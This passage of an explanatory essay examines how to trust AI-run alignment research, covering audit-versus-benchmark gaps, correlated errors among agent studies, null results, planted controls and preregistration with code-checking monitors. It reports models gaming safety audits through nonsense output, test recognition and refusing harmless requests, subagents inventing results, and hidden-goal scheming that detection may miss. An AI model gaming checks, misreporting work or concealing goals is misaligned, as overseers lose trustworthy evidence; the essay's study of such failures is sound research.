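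Safety gains also shrank toward the top of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues audited four prompt-injection methods from different parts of the ranking. The untrained model scored 8.7, where lower is safer. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 7.8, one at the tenth percentile 5.6, one near the middle 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that small models may be near their limit, or that improvement is steady but looks flat on this scale. The top of the ranking would also look flat if methods got there partly through lucky scores. Four methods for each of two faults are too few to distinguish these explanations.

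In another run on sycophancy, agents could train only methods that a judge model considered novel. The best score rose from 23% to 34%, but the winning model behaved worse in the audit than the winner of the ordinary run and only slightly better than the untrained model. An agent that saw only the visible score would consider this run a clear improvement.

Using the audit as the target removes the difference between the two measures, but also the independent test. Chen and colleagues did this when Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on the audit, against 72% for the released model. The result shows that an agent can optimise the audit with modest resources. In two related runs on larger open models, the researchers added checks for four ways of improving the audit score without becoming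 safer: producing nonsense (which a judge finds harmless), recognising the test, refusing harmless requests, and making one fault worse while reducing others.

### More analysis and new experiments

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that repeated attempts improve software but can mislead in empirical science. A coding agent runs its program against tests, and each failure rules out a wrong program. A data-analysis agent that keeps trying new models on the same dataset rules out very little, because the data already fit many explanations. More analysis only adds plausible explanations unless someone runs an experiment for which they predict different results.

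Two agents received the same American health survey and opposite goals, and were told to make only defensible choices. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression. It reported that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for every 10 extra units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The other had to find no relationship and reported an estimate of almost exactly zero (p = 0.855).

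The two reports conflict less than they appear to. The second agent's 95% interval, converted to the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060, so it contains the first agent's estimate. The second agent had chosen an analysis too imprecise to detect an effect that small. A reader who compared the intervals would notice this, but one who saw only one report would miss it and reach a conclusion that depended on that agent's instructions.

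Hill-climbing agents are in a better position than these two because they run new experiments. Each proposed method produces a new model, and a bad method usually gets a bad score. But every experiment uses the same measurement, so a method that works by making the model refuse more will keep scoring well on a benchmark that rewards refusal. Finding out whether the model is less willing to cause harm or less willing to do anything requires testing it on harmless requests, and someone has to decide to include them.

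Fa and Culjak propose that researchers accept a claim produced with an agent only when it comes with a serious attempt to refute it. Researchers used to write the next paper instead of checking seriously because checking took too much time, but agents make it nearly as easy as the original analysis. Under this proposal, the manager would use part of the computing budget to test M on new questions designed to make it fail, instead of trying a 151st variant. That could keep him from trusting a gain that doesn't generalize. The jailbreak teams had 405 methods that passed every check in the loop, and the researchers discovered that the winners lacked a general benefit only when they scored them on benchmarks outside it.

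## Many studies run by one AI system

Scoring a method on benchmarks from outside the search is a weaker check if the same AI system also designs those benchmarks. Suppose the manager wants to be more certain that method M reduces sycophancy and asks for ten separate studies. Ten research agents each write their own prompts and choose their own questions and judges. But all ten run on the same language model, which tends to write grading instructions that accept a polite, evasive reply as a correction, so most of the studies will be lenient in the same way. The ten reports will agree, and the manager will probably take this as strong evidence.

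Part of the error in each study comes from chance, such as which questions the agent happened to write. The rest comes from a shared default, an option that the model usually picks when the instructions don't specify one. Averaging the ten results reduces the first part but doesn't change the second.

### What ten similar studies are worth

Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two studies. If all the studies are equally precise, the average of n studies is as precise as the average of

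n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten studies with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one household.

| Correlation between studies | 10 studies count as | 100 studies count as | 1,000 studies count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

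The effective number of independent studies cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between studies, however many are run. A correlation of 0.1 hardly matters to someone who reads two papers, but it means that a thousand papers count as at most ten independent ones.

The manager can't see the correlation from the reports. Suppose chance events move each estimate of M's effect by about 3 percentage points, and the model's defaults move all ten estimates together by another 3 points or so. The correlation is then 0.5, and the average of the ten studies is typically off by about 3.1 points. But the estimates differ from one another only because of the chance events, so if he calculates a standard error from their spread, he gets about 0.9 points, less than a third of the real uncertainty.

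### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

Bowkis and colleagues consider this problem in the decision to deploy a new AI system. They imagine that an AI agent has produced ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Treated as independent evidence, the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But they may all assume the same theory of how such systems behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong, even if each is otherwise sound.

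The effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before anyone reads the papers, the chance that the successor is scheming is 20%. A safe system passes every test. A scheming system passes each test half the time if the theory is right, and always if it is wrong. After ten passes, someone who takes the theory for granted will put the chance of scheming at about 1 in 4,000. Someone who allows a 10% chance that the theory is wrong will put it at about 1 in 40. Another hundred papers of the same kind would barely change the second figure. Research that cut the doubt about the theory from 10% to 1% would lower it to about 1 in 370.

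Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to three sources: agents that share weights and training, human reviewers who share biases, and research methods that share assumptions. They also warn that papers in a group can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and also records whether they match, no two of the three results are correlated. But two heads guarantee a match, so the chance of getting two heads and a match is one in four, rather than the one in eight expected if all three results were independent. The formula above uses only correlations between pairs, so it can understate the chance that every study is wrong at once.

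A reviewer could try to avoid the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent picks them, the reviewer depends on its judgement of which papers matter.

### Defaults in data analysis

Finding a model's defaults requires running it many times on the same question. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trades and price quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. One hundred agents ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on its Opus 4.6. Each worked alone on six questions about how the market had changed. The study followed the design that Menkveld and colleagues used with human finance teams.

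The agents disagreed, often because of a single choice. When they tested whether trading volume had changed, those that measured it in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance among the 150 estimates. On three of the other questions, the most important choice explained only 14% to 21% of the variance.

The choice of method varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which tests whether one price change predicts the next. All the Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare price movements over short and long intervals. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex, and 34 of them measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the Codex estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the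 Claude agents. Someone who read only the Codex studies would see near agreement that volume had fallen, and would have little reason to suspect that another defensible measure gives the opposite answer.

All 150 Claude agents estimated change over time by fitting a trend line. None calculated relative changes, whereas 58% of the human teams in the earlier study did. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions, which asked for an average change per year, may have favoured a trend line.

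The instructions are probably not the whole explanation. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the original questions 158 times, with the same instructions and data description that the 164 human teams had received. Most runs still fitted a linear trend, while the human teams were spread more evenly across several methods. A fair number of human teams removed outliers or left out the opening and closing minutes of trading, but the AI runs rarely did. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices.

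The effect on the results was less consistent than the effect on the choices. The middle half of the AI estimates covered a narrower range than the middle half of the human estimates on three of the six questions, an equal range on one and a wider range on two. The AI range was narrower on all six only after Huang and colleagues replaced each estimate with the result of a standard analysis that used the same main choices. The raw estimates probably also reflect coding details that the list of forks leaves out.

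AI estimates can also cluster tightly around a different value from the human ones. On whether clients' share of trading had changed, the middle half of the AI estimates lay within 0.1 percentage points of one another, at a fall of about 3.7% a year, while the human median was a fall of 3.3%. Huang and colleagues call such departures "AI errors" but take no position on which answer is right, and the default that the AI runs share may well be the better choice.

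### Agreement by copying

Agents can also agree because they have read the same material. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, each agent received a written review from another AI system after the first round. 42% of the agents then changed a measure, but the spread of results hardly changed. After each agent read the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% in the groups of agents that settled on a common measure. On trading volume, however, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches and concluded that the agents were imitating the reports.

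Both causes may have contributed to the convergence in Anthropic's two studies. When Wen and colleagues let nine agents choose their own starting points, the agents soon settled on a few kinds of method, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents could read one another's findings on a shared forum. But Claude's ideas were similarly skewed when the researchers had it write a large pool of them before any experiments, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only reduced the skew. This suggests that some of the convergence came from the model itself.

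In the August study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two replies. Chen and colleagues attribute these patterns to the dominant papers on each fault. The agents also shared a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard, so their choices of method were not independent.

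The agents could correct these defaults about how to train the model, because every training run was scored. For jailbreaks and for concealing uncertainty, they moved from imitating example replies to preference optimisation once it scored better. The scores don't test a default about what counts as sycophancy, because that default determines how the runs are scored.

### Many specifications and few differences

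Alizadeh and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about diversity. In their study of immigration and support for social policy, human teams tested an average of 16 statistical models, Codex runs 18 and Claude Code runs 53. On most outcomes, the agents' estimates were distributed much like the human teams' estimates. None of the agents' models matched a human model on all 174 decisions that the researchers coded.

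Alizadeh and colleagues also measured the similarity of every pair of models, as the share of choices made in either model that appear in both. The median was 0.70 for pairs of models from Codex and about 0.45 for pairs from the human teams or from Claude Code. Codex matched the human teams in how many models it ran, but its models were much more alike. Exact duplicates made up 26% to 35% of the models in each group, but the agents' duplicates were concentrated in a few large sets. The largest set of identical models contained 18 for Claude Code, 17 for Codex and three for the human teams.

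Both agents also varied less in which countries they included, one of the choices that had divided the human teams most. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs.

These findings are compatible with Gao and Xiao's. In both studies, the agents produced many different analyses but left out options that people use. Variation makes two studies more independent only when they differ in a decision that affects the answer. An agent that tests 53 models on the same 13 countries learns nothing about the other countries. Similarly, the manager's ten agents could use ten statistical methods and still all rely on the same lenient judge.

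### How alike different models are

Using models from several companies would help only if their defaults differ. On Alizadeh and colleagues' measure, a Claude Code model and a Codex model had a median similarity of 0.55, which is higher than the similarity of either Claude Code (0.38) or Codex (0.45) to the human teams. Gao and Xiao had a second company's model repeat a later exercise, in which AI agents list and rate the defensible options for published papers. The two models agreed on 66% of the options that appeared in both lists. They agreed more often about estimation methods (74%) than about what to measure and on whom (60%).

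These figures measure shared choices rather than the shared errors used in the formula, and two models can make the same choice because it is right. Alizadeh and colleagues also cite earlier work on "algorithmic monoculture", which found that systems built on the same underlying model can make correlated errors. That work supports the concern about one model but doesn't give a value of r for research done by several models.

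### Human fields have conventions too

People also follow one another, so it would be wrong to treat AI systems as conventional and people as original. More than half of the human finance teams calculated relative changes, and papers in graph machine learning often repeat weak baselines. When Chen and colleagues had a language model score ideas for novelty, the human ideas scored slightly below the agents' ordinary winning methods, with 36 against 39 on sycophancy and 41 against 42 on power seeking.

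The reply shows that human studies are correlated too, but not that they are as correlated as AI studies. If the correlation is 0.1 among human teams and 0.5 among runs of one model, a hundred human studies count as about nine independent studies, and a hundred AI studies count as about two. Nobody has measured either correlation for alignment research. The human teams at least used options that the agents never tried, and disagreement between studies can't reveal the effect of an option that none of them tried.

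One advantage of AI defaults is that they are quick and cheap to find. Gao and Xiao's experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human finance study took 343 researchers a combined 27 years of work. If the manager runs an agent fifty times and finds that it nearly always writes a lenient judge, he can correct every later study by adding one sentence to the instructions, which is much faster than changing the habits of a whole field.

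### Making the studies less alike

The gain from mixing models depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose the errors of two studies have a correlation of 0.5 if the same model ran both and 0.2 if different models did. Ten studies split evenly among five models then count as 3.2 independent studies, compared with 1.8 for ten studies by one model. If the correlation between different models is 0.4, the ten mixed studies count as only 2.1. Mixing Claude and Codex would have revealed the disagreement over trading volume, but would do little about the preference for trend lines if the models share it.

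Assigning different starting points has had mixed results. In the April study, it made the agents' scores rise faster and further. In the August study, giving five agents five different human ideas brought no improvement, and idea diversity had no clear relation to scores. Restricting agents to novel methods made the sycophancy winner behave worse in the audit but the power-seeking winner behave much better.

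These results concern the search for a high score, where diversity is useful if it leads to a better method. When the studies are meant to check a claim, diversity is useful even if it improves none of them. The manager could assign the choice at each fork, telling five agents to use a lenient judge and five a strict one. But he would have to know that a fork exists, and the agents' reports may never mention it.

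Sharing findings involves a similar trade-off. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, the best sycophancy score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although they ran each version only once. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that were not isolated found and copied one another's outputs. A team can let its agents share findings while they search for a method, then isolate them while they check it.

It is better to spend some of the budget outside the system. If the correlation is 0.5, ten more studies by the same model raise the total weight of the evidence from 1.8 independent studies to 1.9. One study whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to 2.8, provided the manager weights it properly when he combines the results. A person could run that study, as long as she chooses her prompts and her judge before reading the agents' reports.

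## Knowing whether an experiment worked

Suppose the outside study finds that M has no effect, although all ten agents reported that it reduces sycophancy. The agents may be wrong, or the person who ran the study may have made a mistake, such as training with too low a learning rate or accidentally testing the original model twice. The manager would trust her result if he knew that her experiment had worked. The obvious sign of a working experiment is that it gives the right answer, but he asked for the study because he doesn't know the right answer.

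In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described a circular problem that he called the experimenter's regress. Researchers trust a result if it comes from a good experiment, but they judge whether the experiment is good by whether it gives the correct result. When the correct result is already known, they can use it to check the experiment. For example, a student whose thermometer shows 80 °C in boiling water at sea level knows that the thermometer is faulty. Researchers who build an instrument to find something that nobody has measured before have no known result of that kind to check it against.

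### A laser and a gravitational-wave detector

In the early 1970s, Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had learned from people who had already built one. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge, writing that "we can know more than we can tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and a laser builder can pass on a habit that he never wrote down because he didn't know it mattered.

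TEA lasers were hard to copy, but it was easy to tell whether a copy worked, because a working one can vaporise concrete. Collins himself wrote that there was "never any doubt about when one was working and when it was not" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*).

Joseph Weber's gravitational-wave detectors had no such test. Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, monitored large aluminium cylinders for the tiny vibrations that gravitational waves, ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity, should cause. From 1969 he reported detecting the waves, but six other experiments found nothing. A physicist with a negative result could conclude either that there were no waves to find or that he lacked the skill to find them, Collins writes in notes on his papers for Cardiff University. By about 1975, Collins (2011) recalls,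 no one believed Weber, who never changed his mind. Collins, who interviewed the physicists in 1972 and 1975, argued that experimental criteria could not have settled the dispute, and that the physicists ended it by negotiation, in which careers and social interests played a part.

Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with far more sensitive instruments. This doesn't show that Weber was right, because those waves were much too faint for his cylinders to register.

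### When calibration breaks the circle

Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher and historian of science, is Collins's best-known critic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, he lists ways to judge an instrument without already knowing the answer to the question it is being used to study. Experimenters can calibrate a new spectrometer by checking that it reproduces the known spectral lines of hydrogen. They can stain a cell and see whether the image in the microscope changes as expected, or look at the same cell through microscopes that work on different principles.

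By these standards, Weber's critics had a much stronger case. They fed acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them. Weber's analysis procedure missed such pulses, both when he used it and when they did. The critics exchanged data and programs with one another, and tried Weber's procedure on their own data without finding any waves. A programming error had created false coincidences between Weber's two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. Franklin concedes that no formal rule sets how many such faults are enough to reject a claim, but he considers the rejection of Weber's claim a reasoned one.

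Calibrating a detector with test pulses assumes that they affect it as a gravitational wave would. Collins says in Cardiff University notes that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the calibration. Collins is right that the assumption can be challenged, but Weber would then have had to commit to a claim about how real waves differ from test pulses. The critics had already looked for pulses longer than they expected, which was one likely difference, and each such test left Weber fewer ways to be right.

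Nora Mills Boyd explains in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* that calibration need not be circular, because useful calibration relies on a signal other than the one the experiment is looking for and on procedures that physicists already trust. Those procedures also depend on assumptions, which physicists adopt provisionally and revise when results conflict with them. So calibration avoids circularity when people have independent reasons to think that the known signal resembles the unknown one. Franklin argues that they usually have such reasons, and that gravitational waves were an exception. If the target is so new that nobody can say what resembles it, calibration shows only that the instrument detects the test signal.

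Later writers have drawn on both Collins and Franklin. Godin and Gingras (2002) connect the regress to older sceptical arguments about knowledge and look for a way out in the arguments scientists give one another. Uljana Feest (2016), in *The Experimenters' Regress Reconsidered*, examines the disputed claim that listening to Mozart improves performance on certain mental tasks (the "Mozart effect"). She agrees with Franklin that the checks he describes are valuable and with Collins that tacit knowledge is important. She also argues that doubting other people's experiments can help a field to learn. Weber's critics helped in this way, since each doubt about the detectors suggested another test.

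### Three explanations for a null result

A null result in machine learning can mean that the idea is wrong, the code has a bug, or the settings are poor. A buggy training script often runs to the end and produces a model that answers questions reasonably well, with no obvious sign that anything went wrong.

A null result should change the manager's mind more if the experiment was more likely to be sound. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that M helps. A sound experiment would report a benefit 90% of the time if M helps and 5% of the time if M does nothing. A broken one would report a benefit 5% of the time in either case. If he thinks the experiment is 70% likely to be sound, a null result lowers the probability that M helps from 50% to 27%. If earlier checks have raised his confidence that it is sound to 98%, the same result lowers the probability to 11%.

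Researchers usually look for bugs when a result disappoints them and stop when it looks right. Suppose a method M has no effect, and 30% of the scripts testing it contain a bug. Half of these bugs raise M's score by 8 points and half lower it by 8, so without debugging the errors would cancel out on average. If researchers fix every bug that lowers M's score but publish the results that bugs have raised, the average reported benefit is 1.2 points, and 15% of studies report an 8-point gain. This bias appears even though every fix corrects a real error and no one tries several analyses or ends an experiment early because the numbers look good.

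The physicists Einstein and de Haas also stopped searching for errors when they got the result they expected. They were measuring the gyromagnetic ratio of the electron, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, and their value came out at 1, as their theory predicted. Because the quantity mattered, others repeated the measurement many times and agreed on a value that contradicted the theory. More recently, the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that travelled faster than light. The claim was so implausible that people kept looking for errors, and the collaboration eventually traced the result to a disconnected cable. If the same fault had produced the expected speed, they would have had much less reason to check the cables.

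Stopping when a result looks right is sometimes good practice. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo was looking for particles with a third of the electron's charge. His apparatus first showed charges of every size, which contradicted decades of evidence that charge comes in whole units. He moved two plates further apart and then found only whole units. The sociologist Andrew Pickering emphasises that Morpurgo stopped adjusting when his findings fitted a theory he was willing to accept. Franklin replies that an apparatus which can't reproduce an established fact isn't working, whatever its owner believes. By the same reasoning, a researcher can justify debugging her code until the original model gets its published score. If she debugs until M beats the original model, she is using the answer she hopes for as the test of her code. Morpurgo's case is harder to classify, because the adjustment that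 restored the known result also gave him an answer to his question.

### Blaming the idea or the set-up

Interpreting a null result takes judgement, as the failed production test in Anthropic's April 2026 study shows. Wen and colleagues suspected that the test failed because they had elicited the model's guesses crudely, not because of the method itself. They had some evidence for this, since the guesses on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. But they had not yet tried a better way of eliciting them, such as letting the model reason first.

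The explanation is plausible, but researchers who believe in a method can nearly always find one like it. Two runs would test it. The first uses the production code on the original chat data, and a high score there would make a bug unlikely. The second tries the method on the production data with artificially accurate guesses in place of the weak ones. If the method then works, the weak guesses were the bottleneck. If it still gains nothing, the method itself probably doesn't suit the data.

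Wen and colleagues discuss the same judgement in agents, comparing two ways to choose the next idea. An evolutionary search keeps and modifies the ideas with the best scores. If an idea scores badly because its gradients explode (the corrections applied during training grow out of control), the search may abandon that whole line of research. A language-model agent could read the training log, see the problem, change the settings and run the idea again, "potentially recovering a strong result from what looked like a dead end."

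The agent's approach is better when the log contains a sign of failure that doesn't depend on the score, such as exploding gradients, which a researcher would want to fix even after a good result. But an agent can also find something to adjust when the only thing wrong is a low score. If a useless idea has a 5% chance of looking good in each independent run, it has a 23% chance of looking good at least once in five runs. An agent that diagnoses failures will therefore rescue more good ideas than the search does, and also more bad ones. A person reading the log can distinguish the two cases by asking whether the agent would have made the same repair if the score had been high.

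### Why the original researchers rejected two papers

Agents can also give up too early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

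Poor engineering was not the reason, since the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help. Subagents invented or misstated results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The human reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents then rejected those hypotheses based on small tests. The first question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers that training sets. The agent hoped to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but dropped this claim after an early null result. David Africa, one of the original researchers, attributed the agent's failure to produce misaligned behaviour largely to its small, homemade training sets, because such behaviour is "finicky to elicit by default," as people who have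 produced it before know from experience. The null result may have reflected the agent's lack of skill, but the agent treated it as a fact about models.

The second question concerned an alarm that uses the internal signals of a model for tabular data to warn when the model is losing accuracy on new data. The agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that the internal signals offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". He added that in his own experience the signals the agent had tried don't work, so the individual null results were probably right. The agent's mistake was to generalise from a few failures to every possible signal.

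At one point, a test on a second model seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding. The agent checked the statistics and found an error. This check was useful, but checking only surprising results misses errors in the unsurprising ones.

The agents also received repeated AI reviews, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, so they could have run larger tests. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in about two days, but its tests were also too small, and it reported a negative finding.

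Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The task may have encouraged the error, since the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that their evidence was inconclusive. A manager can remove that pressure by accepting "I couldn't tell" as an answer.

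### Working code and the wrong test

Smaller statistical choices can fail in the same way. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) introduces 425 tasks, built from published research and teaching materials, that give an agent a dataset and a hypothesis and let it choose the statistical test. In one task, the question was whether tumours with more mutations also contain a higher proportion of cancer cells. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values in the data, ran an ordinary linear regression anyway, and reported a highly significant relationship that depended on those values. A test that uses only the ranks of the values, which limits the influence of extreme ones, found no significant relationship.

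GPT-5.4 reached the reference conclusion 92.9% of the time on the easier tasks and 58.3% of the time on the harder ones, which needed more careful modelling or contained planted data problems. Tossing a coin would give 50%. GPT-5.4's p-value was also close to the reference value in only 30.5% of the harder attempts.

In these percentages, any departure from one reference analysis counts as an error, though some departures may be defensible. The team allowed for this when training its own agent, Fisher-R1, by rewarding it for matching the p-value and the conclusion but not for choosing a particular test. The researchers inspected one attempt at every task by the smaller version of Fisher-R1 and found no arithmetic errors separate from the choice of data and model. The largest group of failures came from how the agent had specified the model or design, and rerunning the code would reproduce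 those mistakes exactly.

### Planting the answer

The manager can't check an agent's verdict on M against the truth, but he can test the agent on cases he created, where he knows the truth. A positive control contains a real effect that a sound study should find, and a negative control contains no effect. Weber's critics used positive controls when they fed pulses into their detectors, and Rewolinski and colleagues used negative controls when they gave Codex shuffled datasets.

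For a study of sycophancy, he could plant the following cases.

| What the manager plants | What a sound study reports | What another answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The original model under two names | No difference | The agent finds effects that don't exist |
| Two sets of replies, one edited so that 8 points fewer give way | A fall of about 8 points | The test is too small, or the judge can't recognise a correction |
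| A model trained for as long as M on ordinary conversations | Little or no change | Any extra training moves the score, so M's content may not matter |
| A bug that hides M's benefit, such as swapped training labels | The bug | The agent blames the idea for faults in the code |
| A bug that flatters M, such as test answers in the training data | The bug | The agent debugs only disappointing results |

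The third case resembles a control that Africa found missing from the agent's paper on personality traits. The last two cases need to go together, because an agent that finds the bug that worsens results but misses the one that improves them will produce false successes.

The agent shouldn't know which cases are planted, and a person should keep the key. The manager also needs several copies of each case. With 200 questions per model, a planted fall from 30% to 22% would be statistically significant only about 45% of the time, so one miss proves little. If the agent missed it repeatedly, the manager would learn, before interpreting a null result for M, that the test needs more questions, about 630 per model for a 90% chance of detection. If the agent reports an improvement in six of 20 comparisons between identical models, the manager should assume that its false-positive rate is nearer 30%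 than 5%.

Planted cases can mislead the researcher if the agent recognises them. Edited replies may read oddly, and an agent that suspects a test may check its work more carefully than usual. The researcher can reduce this problem by using replies from real models that differ by a known amount.

Weber's problem is harder. Sycophancy about facts is easy to plant in a model because people can recognise it. Scheming has been studied for much less time, and nobody has a confirmed natural example to copy. Researchers can train a model to pursue a hidden goal and see whether an agent's detection method finds it, but a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training might leave different traces. If the method finds every planted goal but nothing in a new system, the manager has learned only that the system probably has no hidden goal of the planted kinds.

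He can roughly estimate what the method would miss by having several people independently plant goals in ways that the agent developing the method never sees. If the method finds nine out of ten goals of the familiar kinds and three out of ten of the others, the second rate is the better guide to how well it would find a kind that nobody has thought of planting, though even that rate may be too optimistic.

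## Fixing the choices before the results are seen

Planted cases can show the manager whether an agent runs sound studies, but they don't stop it from choosing a judge after seeing which one favours M. He can prevent that by settling the choices before any results exist. He writes down the test questions, the wording of the user's messages, the judge's instructions, the number of training runs and the result that would count as success, and the agent has to follow the plan. Researchers call this preregistration, and they usually deposit the plan in a public registry that records the date, so readers can compare it with the finished paper.

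In a registered report, researchers send a journal their question and methods before they collect data, when reviewers can still ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result, so the researchers don't need a significant result to get published.

### What happened to positive results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. In 2000, a public registry of trials opened, where researchers had to name their main outcome. Nearly half of the later trials found a benefit on some other outcome, which the researchers might have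 presented as the main one if they had been free to choose after seeing the results.

Other things changed around 2000. Standard treatment for heart disease had improved, for example, which made it harder for a new drug to show a further benefit, so the comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to registration.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists tested, because studies with the usual target of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would support only about 80% of hypotheses even if all of them were true. Some of the gap may come from what people choose to submit as registered reports, since many were replications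 of findings that others already doubted. Among the registered reports that tested original hypotheses, about half found support.

Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish has a weaker record. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but reported positive results just as often.

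One reason may be that authors don't keep to their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. Two studies followed their plans, and only one of the other 25 disclosed every departure. Many departures were probably sensible, but a reader who trusted the journal's preregistration badge would not have known about them.

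### What a plan cannot repair

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that preregistration doesn't address psychology's deeper problem, which is weak theory. If a theory doesn't imply a definite prediction, a researcher can register almost any prediction as a test of it, and the result will be little evidence for or against the theory. The manager could have the same problem. If he registers a judge that can't tell a correction from flattery, the agent can follow his plan perfectly and he will still learn nothing about sycophancy. Defenders of preregistration can accept all of this because its purpose is narrower, which is to keep the p-value meaningful by ensuring that the data did not influence the choice of test.

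Other critics worry about exploration. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow (2016), in *Why Preregistration Makes Me Nervous*, feared that preregistration would lead her field to value planned tests above discovery. The rules allow researchers to report unplanned analyses if they label them as such. Vaccaro, who wants researchers to preregister experiments on AI agents, says the aim is to make the research process legible without constraining creativity. But the worry is more serious if editors and managers treat everything labelled "exploratory" as second-rate.

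Gunsilius and colleagues note that specifying an analysis completely in the first prompt would remove a research agent's opportunity to select one that gives a favourable result. It would also remove much of the reason for using an agent, and they say people don't typically use agents this way.

### A methods paper before the experiment

Chen and colleagues found a compromise for their search for training methods. The agents were free to try anything within the rules, but they had to write down each method before they could test it. The procedure for each method had six steps:

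1. The agent ranks a few candidate methods and picks one.
2. It writes a short paper with no results. The paper covers the motivation, related work with at least five references, the training objective, the data and how the agent will build them, the training settings, and declarations that the method follows the rules.
3. The system freezes the paper under a permanent identifier.
4. One monitor, running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data, imitate the agent or another leading model, or generate training data with a larger model.
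5. Another monitor compares the code with the paper. It rejects the method if the code does something materially different, or if the paper leaves out a detail that a reader would need to repeat the run.
6. The agent trains the model and sends it for scoring. The scoring program refuses any method without approval, and editing the code cancels the approval. The score appears on the forum beside the original paper, word for word.

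An agent therefore can't explain a surprising score by rewriting what the method was supposed to do. The check in step 5 also addresses the kind of unreported departures from the plan that Claesen and colleagues found, because someone compares the plan with the work every time, which few reviewers in psychology have time to do.

The procedure fixes each method but doesn't limit the search for methods. The sycophancy run produced 221 methods, and the agents that wrote the last few papers could see about 200 earlier scores on the same benchmarks. After that many attempts, a high score may be partly luck, and freezing the paper doesn't correct for this. The procedure does leave a complete list of attempts, which readers need to estimate the effect of luck and which published research rarely provides. It also doesn't require a paper to make a prediction, such as which benchmarks should improve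 and by how much, and without one no score can contradict the paper.

The agents and the monitors also ran on the same model, so if an agent omits a detail as too obvious to mention, the monitor may not flag the omission.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

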